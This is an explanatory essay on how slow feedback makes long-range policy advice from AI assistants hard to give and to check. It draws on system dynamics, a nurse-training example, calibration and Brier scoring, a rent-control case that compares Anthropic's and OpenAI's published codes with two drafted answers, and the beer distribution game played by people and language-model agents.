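# How an AI advisor should handle policy questions with slow feedback

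## Why slow feedback makes policy advice hard to give and hard to check

A health official asks an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, whether the government should pay for more nurse training. The government would spend the money this year, but the main effects on staffing and patient care would take about ten years to show. The assistant gives a clearly written answer within seconds, and nobody can check it against the results until the mid-2030s.

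A policy decision has slow feedback when its results arrive so late, or so far from where it was made, that the people who made it can hardly learn from them. Decisions about housing, interest rates, climate and flood defence all have this problem to some degree. Their effects are hard for an advisor to predict because they are delayed and act back on their own causes. The advisor is also hard to check, because there is barely any long record of past successes and failures.

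### Stocks, flows and delays

The usual vocabulary for the prediction problem comes from system dynamics, a method of simulating social and economic systems on a computer. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began developing it in 1956. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. In a bathtub, the water is the stock, and the tap and drain control the flows. A country's nurses are also a stock, which grows as newly trained nurses join and shrinks as others retire or resign. People misjudge even simple stocks, including the carbon dioxide in the air.

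A feedback loop exists where the state of a stock influences the flows that change it. Forrester illustrated this with a glass of water in an interview with Willem Oltmans for *On Growth* (1974). The tap fills the glass, but the person at the tap watches the water level and turns the tap off, so the level also controls the tap. This works because the person sees the level at once. If a long hose delayed the water by a minute, a person who waited for a full glass before turning off the tap would make it overflow, because water would keep arriving for another minute.

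Forrester had seen the effects of slow feedback at General Electric, whose appliance plants in Kentucky swung between overtime and layoffs. According to *The Prophet of Unintended Consequences*, a profile in strategy+business, he charted how the company's own hiring and inventory decisions affected orders and sales. The pattern resembled a gun mount that overshoots its target, then overcorrects and misses on the other side. Delays in ordering made the swings larger.

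### Causes far from their symptoms

Forrester (1971) argued in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* that people learn from simple systems that causes lie close to their effects, and then apply this lesson where it fails. Someone who touches a hot stove gets burned immediately, but in a city or an economy, the cause of a problem may lie years back and in a different part of the system. People can easily misidentify it, because there is usually something close to the symptom in time and place that looks like the cause, although the same larger process produces both.

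Forrester's main example was a city that builds cheap housing in poor districts because the existing homes are bad. In Forrester's model, the new homes attract people who need work and occupy land that employers could have used. Jobs per resident fall, the district gets poorer, and demand for cheap housing rises again. The policy helps at first because more people are housed, but later fewer of them have jobs. Forrester wrote that a policy that helps in the short run usually does harm in the long run. By this reasoning, a depressed city should have less cheap housing.

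That conclusion needs a lot of evidence about how strongly housing draws people in and whether employers would take the land. Forrester acknowledged that he had not estimated such things statistically. In his account, system dynamics models describe how a system is built and how people in it decide, and they are only as good as the expertise behind them.

Critics attacked this feature, mostly in the world model that Forrester published the same year. The model linked population, capital, natural resources, pollution and food, and it ended in decline or collapse unless people held back growth. The economist William Nordhaus, later a Nobel laureate, subtitled his critique "measurement without data". In *World dynamics*, Nordhaus (1973) counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships and complained that not one came from data or empirical studies; the chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends Forrester,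 quotes the passage in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Speaking to Oltmans, Nordhaus singled out the assumption that population grows faster as people get richer. Almost every study had found the reverse, and changing that assumption in a simplified version of the model changed the outcome from scarcity to record affluence.

Technology was another weak point. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, took up the closely related models of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report by Forrester's colleagues, and asked how much technical progress would keep income per head from falling. With population growing 1% a year and resource use shrinking 0.5% a year, and with weights of 0.2 and 0.1 for the two drags, the answer was

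0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year.

Developed countries had historically managed 1 to 2%. The *Limits* models allowed for no continuing progress, so decline was close to being built in.

Forrester, Low and Mass replied to the 1973 critique in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974). As Bardi recounts it, they mainly objected that Nordhaus had taken one equation, which relates births to living standards with everything else fixed, and compared it with historical figures in which everything else was changing. When they ran the whole model, birth rates and income moved together roughly as they had in the record. Forrester also told Oltmans that the model did include technology, as part of capital. The 1971 paper had already made a more general defence, that legislators act on models anyway, using mental ones that nobody can inspect.

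The reply looks right about the population graph, and the general defence is good, but neither point justifies the forecasts. Rough agreement with the past is a weak test for a curve that runs to 2100, and if a fraction of a percent of technical progress separates growth from decline, someone has to measure that progress. Nordhaus also conceded that the gloomy scenario could come true and that only evidence about the real economy would settle the matter. So an advisor can take from Forrester the habit of looking for delays and decoys, but needs other sources for the sign and size of any particular effect.

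### A shortage of nurses

Delay causes harm even when everyone agrees on the assumptions. Suppose a country lacks 1,000 nurses, and training takes four years. Each year the ministry opens training places for half of that year's shortage. For simplicity, nobody drops out or retires, and the number of nurses the country needs stays the same.

| Start of year | Nurses who finish training | Visible shortage | Places opened | Students now in training |
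|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 1,750 |
| 6 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1,250 |
| 7 | 500 | surplus of 500 | 0 | 750 |
| 8 | 500 | surplus of 1,000 | 0 | 250 |
| 9 | 250 | surplus of 1,250 | 0 | 0 |

By year 2 the ministry has enough students to end the shortage. But the number it watches stays at 1,000 for two more years, so it opens another 1,250 places, all of them surplus.

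A review's verdict depends on when it is done. A reviewer in year 4 finds that the ministry has opened 2,000 places and the shortage is unchanged, and may well recommend opening more. In year 6 the shortage is zero and the policy looks perfect, but 1,250 unneeded nurses are still in training. When the surplus peaks in year 9, the ministry has not opened a place for four years, and something else, such as a hiring freeze at the hospitals, will probably look like the cause.

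In theory, the ministry can easily avoid a surplus by subtracting the students already in training before it halves the shortage. It then opens 500 places, then 250, then 125, and the total never passes 1,000. But people tend to neglect orders they have already placed, even when they have the figures in front of them. Real workforces also lose people to retirement every year. These losses would slowly use up the surplus, and a ministry that had stopped training would then face another shortage.

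### Why experience does not cure this

This cycle takes nine years, which makes it hard for the ministry to learn from experience. An official with a thirty-year career sees about three cycles, each under different ministers and in a different economy. By contrast, a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning gets about 3,650 results in ten years, each within a day.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in judgment, and Gary Klein, who admired experts in the field, agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be predictable, and the expert must have had the opportunity to learn its regularities. A fire captain who judges that a floor will hold soon finds out whether it does. The nurse planner lacks that opportunity, even if the system is perfectly regular, as it is in the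 table. The planner may feel just as sure as the captain, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy.

More evidence would help less than one would hope. John Sterman, a former student of Forrester's who teaches at MIT, examined the barriers to learning from it in *Learning from Evidence in a Complex World* (2006). These barriers include the difficulty of seeing delayed and distant effects in a complex system, and people's tendency to interpret even strong evidence as confirming what they already believe. A ministry convinced that it trains too few nurses will read the unchanged shortage in year 4 as proof that it was right.

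An AI assistant has read about far more policies than any official will live through. This is a real advantage, but it does not remove the difficulty, because the people who wrote those accounts also faced slow feedback. If most reports on a programme date from year 4 or year 6, an assistant that has read them all has mostly learned how people judged the programme in those years.

### Checking stated confidence

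An advisor who is unsure can still give probabilities, and these can be more or less accurate. An advisor is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. One claim is not enough to judge calibration. If an event given a 70% probability doesn't happen, the advisor may have been wrong, or the event may have been among the 30% expected not to happen.

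The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

Suppose an advisor believes that a policy has a 70% chance of working. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and retreating to 50% also gives 0.25. In general, an advisor who believes *q* and states *p* expects a score of

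(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A grading method with this property, under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, is a proper scoring rule. Plenty of reasonable-looking methods lack it. If the grader takes the plain difference and skips the squaring, the same advisor expects 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the grading rewards bluster.

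The Brier score also penalizes an advisor who is calibrated but useless. If half of all policies work, an advisor who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. An advisor who can sort the policies into a group with a 90% chance of working and a group with a 10% chance, and states those odds, gets a better score of 0.09.

Researchers have graded AI models this way on questions with known answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that the models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, as it does in people. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and their Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so an official cannot assume that a model known for right answers also gives reliable probabilities.

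Forecasts can't be graded until their outcomes are known. A hundred ten-year forecasts made this year won't have a Brier score until 2036, when the model that made them will probably be long out of use. Until then, evaluators can only score the model on other questions that resolve sooner.

### Confidence out of scope

Relying on that score can lead to out-of-scope confidence, meaning confidence that an advisor carries over to a horizon, scale, population or set of conditions where nobody has tested the basis for it. The horizon is the time between giving the advice and being able to check it.

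Suppose one region paid bursaries to 200 school leavers training as nurses, and two years later more of them were still enrolled than in a comparison group. An assistant could reasonably be 85% confident that the bursaries kept these students in training. But the official asking for advice wants to know about national staffing in ten years. Students still enrolled after two years may have left nursing after ten. One region can borrow teachers and hospital placements from its neighbours, but a whole country cannot. If the national scheme is meant for forty-year-olds with children, the trial tested a different population. And if the trial ran while other jobs were scarce, the bursaries may not keep anyone in training during a boom. The 85% does not account for any of these differences. The official would need to know which one matters most, because a longer follow-up would not show whether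 the scheme works at national scale, nor would a bigger trial show whether it works in a boom.

Experiments on language models give some reason to worry about such transfers. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems to state its confidence before and after reasoning. Much of the improvement carried over to other question sets, though calibration there remained difficult. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tests probes, small programs that estimate a model's chance of being right from its internal activity. The probes worked fairly well on new questions in a familiar field but not consistently in a new field. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports the worst result, which is that on much harder biomedical questions, a right answer was about as likely as a wrong one to have the higher confidence. These experiments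 changed the subject or difficulty of questions with known answers. They did not test a ten-year horizon, and it would be optimistic to assume that calibration transfers better to that.

An official cannot tell from the fluency of the assistant's prose how well a long-run forecast is supported. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and its training text is full of fluent claims about the long-run effects of policies, written by people who could not check them either. "The bursary will reduce vacancies by 2036" reads as well as "The bursary will reduce vacancies by 2028". A stated probability is more useful than a confident tone, but 80% does not show whether the doubt concerns the time horizon or the population. The official learns this only if the assistant explains that the result comes from one region after two years, and that nobody has yet followed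 these nurses into their jobs.

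## Two published codes for AI assistants, tried on a rent control question

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, have each published a code for how their assistants should behave. Both codes cover honesty and uncertainty, so they apply to questions like the health official's. A mayor's question, "Should we cap rents?", is a good test of them.

Politicians and their staff already use assistants for policy work. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. The same year, New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Reporters in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham, where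 staff had used it for letters, speeches and policy documents.

Rent control suits the test because economists have measured some of its slow effects. An assistant can therefore give a substantive answer, but most of its evidence comes from other cities and other kinds of rent cap.

### San Francisco after 1994

San Francisco has limited rent increases for sitting tenants since 1979. A landlord may raise the rent by a small percentage each year, but can charge the market rate when a new tenant moves in. The original law exempted new buildings and small buildings with up to four apartments, which people thought of as family businesses. In November 1994 voters ended the exemption for small buildings but kept the one for buildings finished after 1979, so a four-apartment house from 1975 came under rent control but a similar house from 1985 did not.

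In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (2019), the economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian used this accident of dates to trace where tenants of both kinds of building later lived and what the owners did with the buildings. Nobody who built a house in 1975 could have foreseen the 1994 vote, so differences that appeared after the vote are probably due to the law.

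Tenants gained first. Five to ten years after the vote, those in the newly controlled buildings were 10 to 20% more likely than the comparison group to be living at the same address, and they were also more likely to have stayed in San Francisco. Older people and long-standing tenants benefited most, since younger tenants tend to move anyway and lose the protection when they do.

Landlords could not charge these tenants the market rent, so some converted their buildings into condominiums and sold the units to people who wanted to live in them. Others redeveloped, because new buildings were exempt. Landlords affected by the law cut the rental housing they supplied by 15%. Diamond, McQuade and Qian calculated that this loss raised rents across the city by about 5%, so future renters paid for much of what the tenants of 1994 gained.

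The 5% figure for rents is less certain than the 15% figure for apartments. The economists could count apartments in old and new buildings and compare them. That comparison can't measure a citywide rise in rents, which affects both groups of buildings, and the economists couldn't observe what rents would have been if San Francisco had voted the other way. They had to calculate the rise from the missing apartments, using an estimate of how strongly renters respond to prices. A rise is plausible, since fewer homes for the same number of renters should cost more, but its size depends on that estimate.

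The paper came out 25 years after the vote. A study in 1997, even an honest and careful one, would probably have shown tenants staying in their homes but missed most of the lost housing, because owners need time to convert or rebuild. The mayor could have come away with the wrong impression.

Much of this may not carry over to the mayor's city. San Francisco has water on three sides and makes building difficult, so developers could not easily replace the lost rentals. A technology boom drove up market rents, which made conversion more tempting. The city also already controlled rents in its larger buildings, so the study measured the effect of extending rent control, not introducing it. The loss could be much smaller in a town with cheap land, flat rents and a ban on condominium conversions. The 15% figure is a good measurement of what happened in San Francisco, but an assistant that forecast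 15% for such a town would be showing out-of-scope confidence.

### Other cities

Konstantin Kholodilin (2024) reviewed 112 empirical studies in *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research*. Rent control generally slows the growth of rents in the homes it covers. The studies also tend to find harms, including higher rents in uncontrolled homes, less maintenance, and tenants staying in homes that no longer suit them. The findings on new construction are more mixed, which makes sense because many laws exempt new buildings.

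In the same month that San Francisco extended its rent controls, Massachusetts voters abolished the ones in Boston, Cambridge and Brookline. David Sims's *Out of Control* (2007) found that the Massachusetts controls had held rents down and led owners to take homes off the rental market, as in San Francisco, but had done little to discourage new building. *Housing Market Spillovers*, by David Autor, Christopher Palmer and Parag Pathak (2014), found that ending rent control in Cambridge also raised the value of nearby buildings that had never been controlled. An owner would count that as a benefit of abolition, though a tenant hoping to buy might not.

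The effects of rent control depend heavily on its design. In 2021 voters in St. Paul, Minnesota, passed a 3% cap on yearly rent increases that at first covered new buildings and still applied when a new tenant moved in. Applications for building permits fell sharply, and within a year the city council exempted new construction for 20 years. St. Paul could have learned little about this problem from San Francisco's law, because that law had never applied to new buildings.

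Studies covering a short period can disagree even about a single law. Catalonia capped rents in about 60 towns and cities from September 2020 until Spain's constitutional court struck the law down in March 2022. *Effectiveness and supply effects of high-coverage rent control policies*, by Jordi Jofre-Monseny, Rodrigo Martínez-Mazza and Mariona Segú (2023), found that rents fell by around 5% and the supply of rental homes did not shrink. *The effect of second generation rent controls*, by Joan Monras and José García-Montalvo (2022), also found lower rents, but in its analysis expensive homes left the market and cheaper ones did not make up for them. Neither team could observe the effect after ten years, since the law lasted 18 months.

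Economists' opinions on rent control are more uniform than these studies' findings. In 2012 the University of Chicago's IGM Forum asked prominent economists whether they agreed that rent limits in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing. About 81% disagreed and 2% agreed. The question did not cover whether sitting tenants were better off, and the San Francisco study later found that they were.

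An advisor can therefore be very confident that a cap helps covered tenants stay, and fairly confident that some landlords will leave the market if the law lets them. The effect on rents across the mayor's city in ten years is much less certain, and depends partly on a law that nobody has drafted yet.

### Whose rent counts

Even perfect forecasts would not settle whether the mayor should cap rents, because the cap helps some people at the expense of others. In an invented city, 10,000 households come under a cap. Each saves $3,000 a year until it moves out, and a tenth of the remaining households move out each year. The city slowly loses rental homes, and all other renters together pay an extra $4 million in the first year. That amount rises by $4 million a year until it reaches $40 million in the tenth year, then stays there. This example leaves out landlords' losses for simplicity.

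| Years counted | Savings for sitting tenants | Extra rent for everyone else | Savings if each dollar counts 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $103 million | $40 million | $155 million |
| 10 | $195 million | $220 million | $293 million |
| 20 | $264 million | $620 million | $395 million |

The last column is for a mayor who thinks a dollar matters more to a tenant who might otherwise lose a home of thirty years than to a newcomer who can choose another city. Over ten years, this mayor should favour the cap and a mayor who counts every dollar equally should oppose it, even though they agree about all the facts. Over four years both would favour it, and over twenty both would oppose it, so the choice of horizon matters as much as the weights. A mayor facing re-election in four years has a reason to prefer the first row. The people who would pay the extra rent in year 15 may not live in the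 city yet, in which case they cannot vote there.

An assistant could be told to take the long view on everyone's behalf. Suyash Fulay, Jocelyn Zhu and Michiel Bakker (2025) tested something similar in *From Delegates to Trustees*, where language models simulated votes on American policy questions in two roles. A delegate votes as the person it represents would vote. A trustee votes for what it judges to be in that person's interest, and the researchers varied how much weight it gave to the short and the long run.

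Trustees that gave more weight to the long run came closer to the expert view on questions where experts largely agree, but moved towards the model's own default position on questions without clear agreement. Rent control raises both kinds of question. Economists mostly agree that it does not increase the supply of affordable housing, but they have no special authority on how much a future tenant should count against a present one. A model told to think of the long run could answer the first question better while letting its own political leanings shape its answer to the second, and the mayor would see only one recommendation. The experiment also used expert agreement as its standard, because nobody could wait to see how the policies turned out.

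### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the code Anthropic uses in training Claude, treats honesty as close to an absolute rule. One part of honesty is calibration. Claude should not convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has, and should follow the evidence even where this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies.

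Suppose the mayor's own housing department writes a memo that cites Catalonia and concludes that a cap will not reduce the supply of rental homes. Claude should tell the mayor that the memo's conclusion is too strong, since it relies on one side of a dispute about an 18-month law. Claude should say the same about a national economic council's claim that rent control always fails, because it ignores the tenants who stayed in their homes.

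Askell and colleagues also rule out vague answers. They call it "epistemic cowardice" to be deliberately noncommittal to avoid controversy or placate someone. "Rent control is a complex issue with arguments on both sides" would be a clear case, because the assistant knows much more than that. Their rule against deception also covers selective emphasis and technically true statements, so an answer that described only San Francisco's first five years could break it even if every sentence were accurate.

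Under other clauses, Claude should protect users' ability to reach their own conclusions, offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views. Claude can follow both these and the earlier clauses fairly well by being frank about the housing supply and restrained about how much weight to give the tenants' interests. This becomes harder when the mayor replies, "Fine, but what would you do?" Claude may then decline to give an opinion and still count as honest, but it may not pretend that the evidence is more balanced than it is.

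One reason Askell and colleagues give for this restraint is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its views could make society's opinions more alike. An assistant with a mistaken theory of housing could mislead five hundred cities in the same direction, where a consultant with the same theory might mislead five. The mistake would also be harder to discover, because researchers learn about rent control by comparing places that chose differently, and they would have little to compare if every mayor followed the same advice.

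### What OpenAI asks of ChatGPT

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's code, the Model Spec, includes a rule of thumb that the assistant should communicate uncertainty when it would, or should, influence what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). Doing so matters more when the uncertainty is greater or the stakes are higher.

This is a useful filter. We don't know exactly how much more likely San Francisco's covered tenants were to stay put, but it is hard to imagine a mayor deciding differently if the figure were 12% rather than 18%. Doubt about whether landlords will convert their buildings could change the decision, since the mayor could restrict conversions or write a review date into the law. The word "should" also matters, because a mayor who cares only about the next election may ignore doubts about year ten, and the assistant ought to raise them anyway.

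OpenAI also listed causes of uncertainty, and the rent question involves all of them. The model may lack local knowledge, its information about state law may be out of date, and the mayor has not said what kind of cap is under discussion. The list also includes predictions of the future and historical counterfactuals, which here include what San Francisco's rents would have been without the 1994 vote.

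Under the 2025 edition, the assistant was to express doubt in ordinary language by default, such as "I think" or "it might be", and to avoid percentages or confidence intervals unless someone asked for them. This rule covered only the assistant's confidence, so it could still use round numbers and ranges for quantities in the world. It could tell the mayor that "rental supply fell by around 15%", but not "I'm 70% confident that yours will fall too" unless the mayor had asked for a probability.

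OpenAI also wanted to avoid empty hedging. In one of its examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The assistant fails if it states a motive as fact or says only that everything is speculation. It should report what is known, offer likely reasons and note that neither company has confirmed them. Similarly, an assistant advising the mayor should describe the evidence from other cities and explain why this city may differ.

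When someone asked for an opinion, the assistant was to present its answer as subjective rather than as an uncertain fact. That distinction is right for the mayor, because "I'm not sure whether future tenants matter as much as present ones" sounds as if more research might settle the question.

OpenAI has revised the code several times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle unsupported premises. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model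 can now take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show the model what to do in hard cases. But one passage in the new edition applies to the mayor's case. OpenAI warns there against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", because this would replace people's judgment with its own. The model should instead raise consequences that the user may have overlooked. Effects on future tenants are a good example, so under this rule the assistant should bring them up and let the mayor decide how much they count.

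### Ranking answers by whether they are right

The 2025 edition also ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI added that the ranking was no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.

The order alone does not determine when the assistant should hedge. Suppose a grader awards 2 points for a confident right answer, 1 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer, −1 for a hedged wrong answer and −2 for a confident wrong answer. An assistant that believes a claim with probability *q* can expect

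2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 2

points from a confident answer and 2*q* − 1 from a hedged one. The confident answer does better whenever *q* is above 50%, and below 50% silence does better than either. Hedging never pays.

If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of 2, a confident answer is worth 6*q* − 4, which beats hedging only when *q* is above 75%. An assistant that is 65% sure that a cap would shrink the rental supply should therefore be confident under the 2-point penalty and hedge under the 4-point penalty. Both penalties are consistent with OpenAI's ranking. OpenAI advises more care when stakes are high, which amounts to raising the penalty, but it does not specify by how much.

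Even with a well-chosen penalty, when the assistant hedges, the mayor can't tell whether it was 55% or 74% sure. Under the Brier score, the assistant does best by stating the probability it actually believes.

Any such grading also requires someone to know the right answer. If the mayor's city adopts a cap in 2027, by the 2040s economists might have a good estimate of its effect on supply. Their estimate for rents across the city would still depend on a comparison with what rents would have been without the cap. Whoever trains the assistant in 2026 has to grade its answers by something else, such as the opinion of human raters or agreement with experts.

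Waiting a little before grading the answer does not necessarily help. If OpenAI graded it after two years, "tenants will find it easier to stay" would probably look right, but "the city will lose rental homes" could well look wrong, because owners would have only begun to convert their buildings. Training on those grades would teach the assistant to ignore the slow effect. Rewarding calibrated forecasts has the same weakness if the forecasts used in training all resolve within months.

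### Two draft answers

A reply that follows Anthropic's code might read like this, if the mayor had attached the housing department's memo:

> A cap would almost certainly help the tenants it covers stay in their homes, and they would notice within a year or two. Over ten years or so, it would probably also reduce the number of homes for rent, unless you limit landlords' ability to convert or redevelop. I'd put that at about 70%. In San Francisco, affected landlords cut their rental housing by 15%, and rents across the city probably rose by a few percent. I think the prediction in your department's memo that supply won't change is too confident, because it relies on a law that lasted 18 months, and another study of that law reached a different conclusion. You and your voters are the ones to decide how much to weigh today's tenants against people who will need a home here in 2040. If you go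 ahead, I'd look first at condominium conversions and whether new buildings are exempt.

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the reply might be closer to this:

> It depends on the kind of cap and what you want it to do. If you mean a limit on yearly increases for current tenants, I think it would help those tenants stay. It might also lead some landlords to sell or convert their buildings, which could push up rents for newcomers over the next decade or more. That seems to have happened in San Francisco, where affected landlords cut their rental housing by around 15%. I'm less sure about your city, because the effect depends on how easily developers can build there and on state law, which may have changed since my last update. I can be more specific if you tell me which buildings the cap would cover and whether rents could return to the market rate between tenants.

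The two drafts are more like each other than either is like a typical evasive answer. Both state the early benefit of rent control plainly, warn of the slower harm, and avoid telling the mayor what to value. Either company's assistant could give a worse answer than its draft, since both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the codes describe.

The 70% is the clearest difference. Askell and colleagues neither require nor forbid percentages, so Claude could have written "probably" instead. A number is easier to challenge than a word like "might", which people take to mean very different probabilities. But the 70% has no track record, so it may look more tested than it is. OpenAI's default avoids that false precision but leaves the mayor unable to tell a slight risk from a likely one. The difference disappears if the mayor asks for a percentage.

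The second draft includes a question about the design of the cap, following OpenAI's advice to attempt an answer and explain what information would improve it. The question is probably more useful to the mayor than a better-chosen probability, because a forecast that averaged the results of rent control in St. Paul and San Francisco would not describe either city.

Neither draft shows where measured results end and reasoning begins. The claim about the first two years rests on many studies of covered tenants, while the claim about year ten rests on a few cities with different laws and on an assumption that the mayor's landlords will behave like theirs. "Almost certainly" and "probably" show that the second claim is weaker, but not that the longer horizon is the reason. Anthropic's passage on honesty and OpenAI's 2025 passage on uncertainty would both permit a sentence giving that reason,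 but neither explains how to write one. An assistant could write, "Nobody has followed a cap like yours for ten years, so from about year three I am reasoning from other cities."

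## The beer distribution game: ordering when deliveries take weeks

Researchers can't rerun San Francisco's 1994 vote to see how often the city loses rental homes, so they use games to run repeated trials of decisions with slow feedback. The best known is the beer distribution game, which grew out of Forrester's work at MIT. Since the 1960s, management students have played it to learn about delays.

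Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Each week, the players fill the orders they receive, and their only decision is how many cases to order or, at the factory, to brew. Shipments take two weeks and orders also take time to reach the supplier, so beer arrives about four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out.

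A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes to a customer costs $1 a week. The team tries to keep the total cost of all four firms low, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each firm starts with 12 cases. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, and eight a week from then on.

### How four extra cases become sixty-four

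Orders would swing even if every player kept careful count, because each firm would raise its orders by twice the increase it sees. After week 5, the retailer sells eight cases a week but for four weeks receives only the four a week it ordered earlier, so its stock falls by 16 cases. To replace them and meet the new demand, it orders 12 cases a week for four weeks. The wholesaler sees orders jump from four to 12, assumes 12 is the new level of demand and, by the same reasoning, orders 20.

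The table compares this calculation with the average peaks that *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) reports for real players. *Management Science* published the study in 1989.

| Firm | Peak weekly orders in the calculation | Average peak among Sterman's players |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer | 12 | 15 |
| Wholesaler | 20 | 19 |
| Distributor | 36 | 27 |
| Factory | 68 | 32 |

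The retailer needs the extra beer for only four weeks, then goes back to ordering eight cases just as the wholesaler's shipments of 20 begin to arrive. The wholesaler ends up with 16 cases too many and cuts its own orders, so the distributor sees demand collapse although customers still buy eight cases a week. Economists call this growing swing in orders the bullwhip effect.

### Beer already on the way

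Sterman collected 48 games over four years and analysed the 11 with reliable records. The 44 players were MIT students and business executives. Their teams' costs averaged $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have cost $204, about a tenth as much, using no more information than the players had. The discarded games, if anything, fluctuated slightly more.

To find out what the players were doing wrong, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

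order = expected demand + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × goods on order),

with no orders below zero, and with unfilled orders counting as negative stock. The number *α* is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to make up each week. The number *β* is the share of goods on order that the player takes into account. A player with a *β* of 1 counts every case on its way, and a player with a *β* of 0 forgets an order until the beer arrives. The rule explained 71% of the variation in orders on average.

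The average *β* was 0.34, so the average player ignored about two-thirds of the beer already on order. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of it. One factory player had an *α* of 0.65 and a *β* of 0. If this player was 20 cases short, the rule would add 13 cases to the order in each of the first three weeks, because none of the beer had arrived yet, for a total of 39 extra cases. With a *β* of 1, the same player would have added 13, then five, then two. In the game, this factory's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and it later had 69 cases in stock.

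After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases, and they blamed it for their losses. Many thought better demand forecasts would have helped, but a perfect forecast would not have stopped the factory player from ordering 39 cases to fill a gap of 20. A manager in this position who consulted an AI assistant would probably ask it to predict demand, and a good prediction would not correct the over-ordering.

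Real managers have order books and more time than the game's players, and Sterman did not think they forget their own orders. The likelier problem is that a market's orders are spread over many firms. A property developer knows which offices it is building but not what every competitor has planned, so developers can respond to a shortage by building far more than is needed. A city government advising on housing would face the same problem.

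### Language models as players

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with AI agents. Each agent was a language model that ran one firm and saw only that firm's situation, unless the researchers chose to share more. They compared the agents' results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played in 12 groups under the same conditions.

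Newer models did much better. Teams of GPT-4o mini, from 2024, had costs roughly twice the students'. Replacing it with GPT-5 mini, from 2025, cut costs by 70%, to 33% below the students'. Costs for Qwen-3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were 77% below the students' without any help, and 80% below in the best configuration, which added improved instructions, shared information and a spending limit.

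Telling every agent what customers were buying that week lowered costs for all the models. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the stronger models did worse with the additions than with that week's figure alone.

The students may be a fair stand-in for managers, since Long and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the two groups did about equally well. But they are a weak benchmark. Sterman's players had costs ten times as high as they would have been under a simple ordering rule. If the Georgia Tech students played that badly, a team with costs 80% lower than theirs would still spend twice as much as a team following the rule.

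A 2026 pilot study, *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, directly compared people and ChatGPT agents with a simple rule. Each person or agent played a production manager who had 25 days to bring a factory's output to a target. They controlled only how much work entered the factory, and the work had to pass through two stocks before it came out. The agents did better than the people, but both did poorly compared with the rule, which was based on Little's law. Under this law, the amount of work in progress equals the rate of output times the time each item spends in the factory. To deliver 10 items a day when each takes three days, a factory needs 30 items in progress.

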